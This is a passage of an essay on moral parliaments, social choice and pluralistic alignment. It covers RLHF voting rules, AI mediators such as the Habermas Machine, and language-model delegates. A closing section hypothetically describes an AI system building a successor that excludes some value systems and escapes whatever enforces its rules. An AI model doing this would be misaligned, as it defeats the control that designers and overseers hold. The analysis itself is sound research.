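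In a footnote, he adds that the parliamentary model doesn't solve this problem, because a person who uses it still has to justify her conclusion to people with different credences. He describes the model as one in which she assigns probabilities to theories and estimates the choiceworthiness of her options, which fits MEC better than a parliament whose delegates bargain. But his objection applies to bargaining too, because her delegates compromise only among her own views.

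Gabriel considers three ways to find fair principles. The first is to look for principles, such as basic human rights, that people already accept for different reasons. A review of 84 documents on AI ethics found that they converged on five principles, including transparency and privacy, but interpreted them differently. However, companies had written the largest share of the documents, and the review found that regions such as Africa and Central Asia were underrepresented.

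The second way is to ask what people would choose behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, which hides their own beliefs and position in society from them. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe, would probably want some human control over it, and might insist that it benefit the worst off. The third way is to combine people's actual views, for example by voting. He says voting can make principles binding because people have endorsed them, which an imagined agreement can't do.

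In a talk, *A Matter of Principle*, Gabriel (2025) describes alignment as the fair treatment of claims and holds that AI should follow principles that come from the right processes. This puts him firmly on the side of delegates for people. But in his 2020 paper he also warns that the present generation may be making serious moral mistakes, as earlier ones did, and that it would be wrong to tie AI too closely to current morality. That is a reason to hedge, which a fair vote among people who all make the same mistake can't do.

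### Counting people's feedback

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) looks at how developers already combine people's views. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers ask people which of two chatbot answers they prefer. They train a second model to predict these preferences, then train the chatbot to produce answers that this model scores highly. When people disagree, this procedure in effect combines their preferences by a vote, although perhaps nobody chose the voting rule.

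Conitzer and colleagues note that some standard versions implicitly use the Borda rule, which gives an answer one point for each answer a person ranks below it. This is risky for chatbots, which often produce several nearly identical answers. Suppose sixty people prefer answer A to answer B and forty prefer B. A wins by 60 points to 40. Now add B2, a slightly worse copy of B that everyone ranks just below B. A gets 120 points, B gets 140 and B2 gets 40, so B wins even though most people prefer A.

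Here an option is copied rather than a theory, and the copy changes the result even though the voters are the same. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), a project that uses voting rules to combine diverse and changing moral views, deliberately includes such near-copies in its demonstrations. For each question, a language model wrote ten answers to match specified moral outlooks, and some of the outlooks were identical.

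People may also exaggerate their feedback to get the result they want. Conitzer and colleagues show that this can work if developers average the scores, but not if they take the median, as Open Philanthropy planned to do with its staff's figures.

They propose choosing the voting rule openly. Several people could rank the same answers, and developers could combine the rankings by a stated rule before training. Developers could also train a model to predict how different kinds of people would rate an answer, then hold a simulated vote among a representative sample of them. In another design, the voters are ethical principles. People justify their rankings by choosing principles from a fixed menu, and the system learns to score answers by each principle and to combine the scores. Delegates for theories would then decide, with weights set by people's feedback.

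A chatbot has one advantage over the owners of the fund because it doesn't have to give everybody the same answer. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that it might answer a controversial question differently on different occasions, or list several typical views. If it drew its answers in proportion to public support, the effects of chance would even out over many conversations, as they would over the districts in Amar's lottery. Drawing answers this way wouldn't work for deciding whether the chatbot should ever help with a dangerous request, since even a small chance of helping could cause a disaster.

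Researchers have since moved from proposing social choice theory for alignment to using it to analyse existing alignment methods. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of this work, reports that researchers have identified conditions under which alignment methods provably violate desirable properties of voting rules. Like Gabriel, it describes alignment as a search for fair principles that account for people's different values.

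### Language models as delegates

Language models can also take part in the discussion itself. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which mediates between people who speak for themselves. Each participant writes an opinion on a question. The model drafts a statement for the group, the participants criticise it, and the model revises it.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the system with 5,734 participants, who preferred its statements to those of human mediators and whose views often moved closer together. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, participants chose the model's statement in 56% of cases, and disagreement fell after the mediated discussions but not after the unmediated ones. Results were consistent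 in a citizens' assembly whose members reflected the country's demographics. The system's statements presented the majority's position better than the human mediators' statements did, but the two did not differ significantly in how well they included the minority's.

*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) describes the mediator as trained to win as much approval as possible and defines the goal as the group's average payoff. If equal scores meant equal satisfaction for the owners of the fund, a statement for C would average 0.8 and one for A would average 0.7. But if C were worth only 0.65 to each person, the mediator would do better to write a statement for A, even though the thirty would get nothing. So a mediator can look for common ground and still side with the majority when the compromise is worth too little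 to each person.

In research first presented in 2023, Jarrett and colleagues replaced some of the participants with language models. They trained the models to write the criticism a particular person would have written of a draft statement, based on the statement and that person's opinion. Their data came from 2,290 people in Britain who had discussed political questions in groups of three to five. They tested the models on 462 people whose answers they hadn't used in training.

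One participant supported a compulsory wealth tax but warned that rich people would leave the country if it was too severe. Writing on her behalf, a small trained model agreed with the draft and said it captured the nuances of the issue. A model thirty times as large included her warning. Training and size both generally helped. When trained models replaced the participants, a program that predicted the participants' approval rated the final statements about as highly as the originals.

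Under this test, a delegate represents a person well if the group's final statement is worth the same to her as if she had spoken for herself, even if the delegate says different things. This makes sense for differences in style, but it can also hide a failure. Jarrett and colleagues noticed that their mediator tended to disregard unusual criticisms. If the mediator would have ignored a person's objection anyway, a delegate who never mentions it still passes the test, because the final statement is the same. The person has lost her chance to be heard, which may matter to her even if it wouldn't have changed the outcome.

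The people whom the delegates represented never judged them, a check that Jarrett and colleagues say future work should include. They intend the delegates for simulations that help designers improve a procedure, not as substitutes for human accountability. Newer models can probably imitate people better, but better imitation would not authorise them to represent anyone. Habermolt's agents come closer to having that authorisation because they interview the people they represent.

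Researchers now use the term *pluralistic alignment* for the aim of making language models represent many values and perspectives. Standard training may work against this aim. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which, after alignment training, models' answers varied less and matched the spread of human answers less well. It also describes Modular Pluralism, a system that connects a general model to several small ones, each representing a demographic group, a culture or a value perspective. The small models therefore include both kinds of delegate. A model for a value perspective can be accurate even if nobody holds that perspective, but a model for a demographic group represents people who might say it misrepresents them.

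Some simulated constituents don't correspond to any real person. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes PERSONA, a dataset with 1,500 invented users for studying pluralistic alignment. Researchers can use them to test whether a method ignores unusual preferences. But researchers can also generate as many invented users as they like, so the number who hold a view is no reason to give that view seats.

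### Who can refuse

The proposals differ most over what people have agreed to and what they can do if they object.

| Proposal | Who or what has influence | What sets the weights | Who or what decides | Without agreement | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ecoffet and Lehman | Theories | Credences | Nash or variance voting | The highest total wins | The designer's choice |
| Kuilman and colleagues | Principles | Fit with people's choices | Borda or another voting rule | The highest score wins | Respondents only judged dilemmas |
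| Gabriel | People | Equal standing | Consensus, veil or vote | A vote can still decide | Actual if people vote |
| Conitzer and colleagues | People or principles | Open, often one vote each | An explicit voting rule | The rule decides, or groups separate | Depends on who chooses the evaluators |
| Jarrett and colleagues | Individual people | One criticism each | An AI mediator | The mediator still writes a statement | To the research only |
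| Tessler and colleagues | People, without delegates | One opinion and criticism each | An AI mediator | The mediator still writes a statement | Participants speak for themselves |

Most of these systems produce a result whether or not anyone agrees with it. This is harmless in an experiment, where participants can reject a statement. It would matter much more if a government adopted the statement as policy or a company used it to train a chatbot that millions of people rely on.

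Developers have often used online job platforms to recruit the people who give feedback. These workers agree to judge a chatbot's answers for pay, but its future users haven't chosen them as representatives. Conitzer and colleagues suggest selecting a representative sample, as citizens' assemblies do, or letting the people affected elect evaluators. An election would authorise the evaluators to represent those people, while a sample could represent them accurately without that authorisation.

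They also discuss a form of exit, in which people who feel that an AI system serves them badly could pool their resources and build another. This would help a group that wants a chatbot suited to its own culture, if the group has enough money and expertise. It would help less if a national government used a single system for everyone. Systems with different goals might also come into conflict.

### Successors that leave a value system out

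A parliament inside an AI system has a further problem, called the problem of ensemble stability, if the system can build its own successor. Suppose four value systems govern the system by majority vote, with 28, 26, 24 and 22 votes. Any three of them can, without breaking the rules, approve a more capable successor that serves only those three. Each of the three would then have a larger share of control, and the fourth would have none.

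If the shares stay in proportion, the three smaller value systems gain most by excluding the largest, so the one that the designers gave the most weight could be the first to be excluded.

Fear of being excluded next would deter them if there were three value systems, with 40, 35 and 25 votes. If any two excluded the third, the larger of the two would then have a majority and could exclude its partner from the next successor. The smaller partner should foresee this and refuse. With four value systems, the same reasoning makes exclusion safer. Once three remain and none has a majority, none can safely join another against the third, so the three can exclude the fourth without much fear.

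Proportional-chances voting could be even worse. If the delegates make no deal, each votes for a successor that serves only its own value system, and a single draw permanently eliminates the other three. The Nash solution gives more protection if the disagreement point is the existing arrangement, because it would then leave out a value system only if that system's delegate got something at least as valuable in return.

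The trustee doesn't have this problem, because her delegates can't vote to change her credences. Ecoffet and Lehman also leave the credences to the designer, who can train the program so that she can change them later without retraining it. But if no one outside the parliament controls the seats, a successor might drop a theory because the other theories' delegates had enough votes, even though nobody had found an argument against it.

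Constitutional entrenchment partly solves this problem for people by putting some rules beyond the reach of an ordinary majority. Under the American constitution, no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. Germany's constitution forbids amendments that would abolish certain basic principles, including democracy and the division of the country into states. Such rules work only as well as institutions enforce them. If a majority takes away a group's votes anyway, the group's members can still protest, go to court or refuse to cooperate. But a value system that the successor leaves out may have no one left to object on its behalf, and the successor may also control whatever was supposed to enforce the rule.

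Entrenchment in a parliament of people binds later generations who never agreed to it. In a parliament of theories, permanent seats would keep a theory in power after someone had refuted it, which conflicts with Gabriel's warning about moral mistakes. It would be better to entrench the rules for changing seats, so that a theory could lose seats because of an argument but not because its rivals outvoted it. A parliament of people should instead entrench each person's vote, whatever that person comes to believe.
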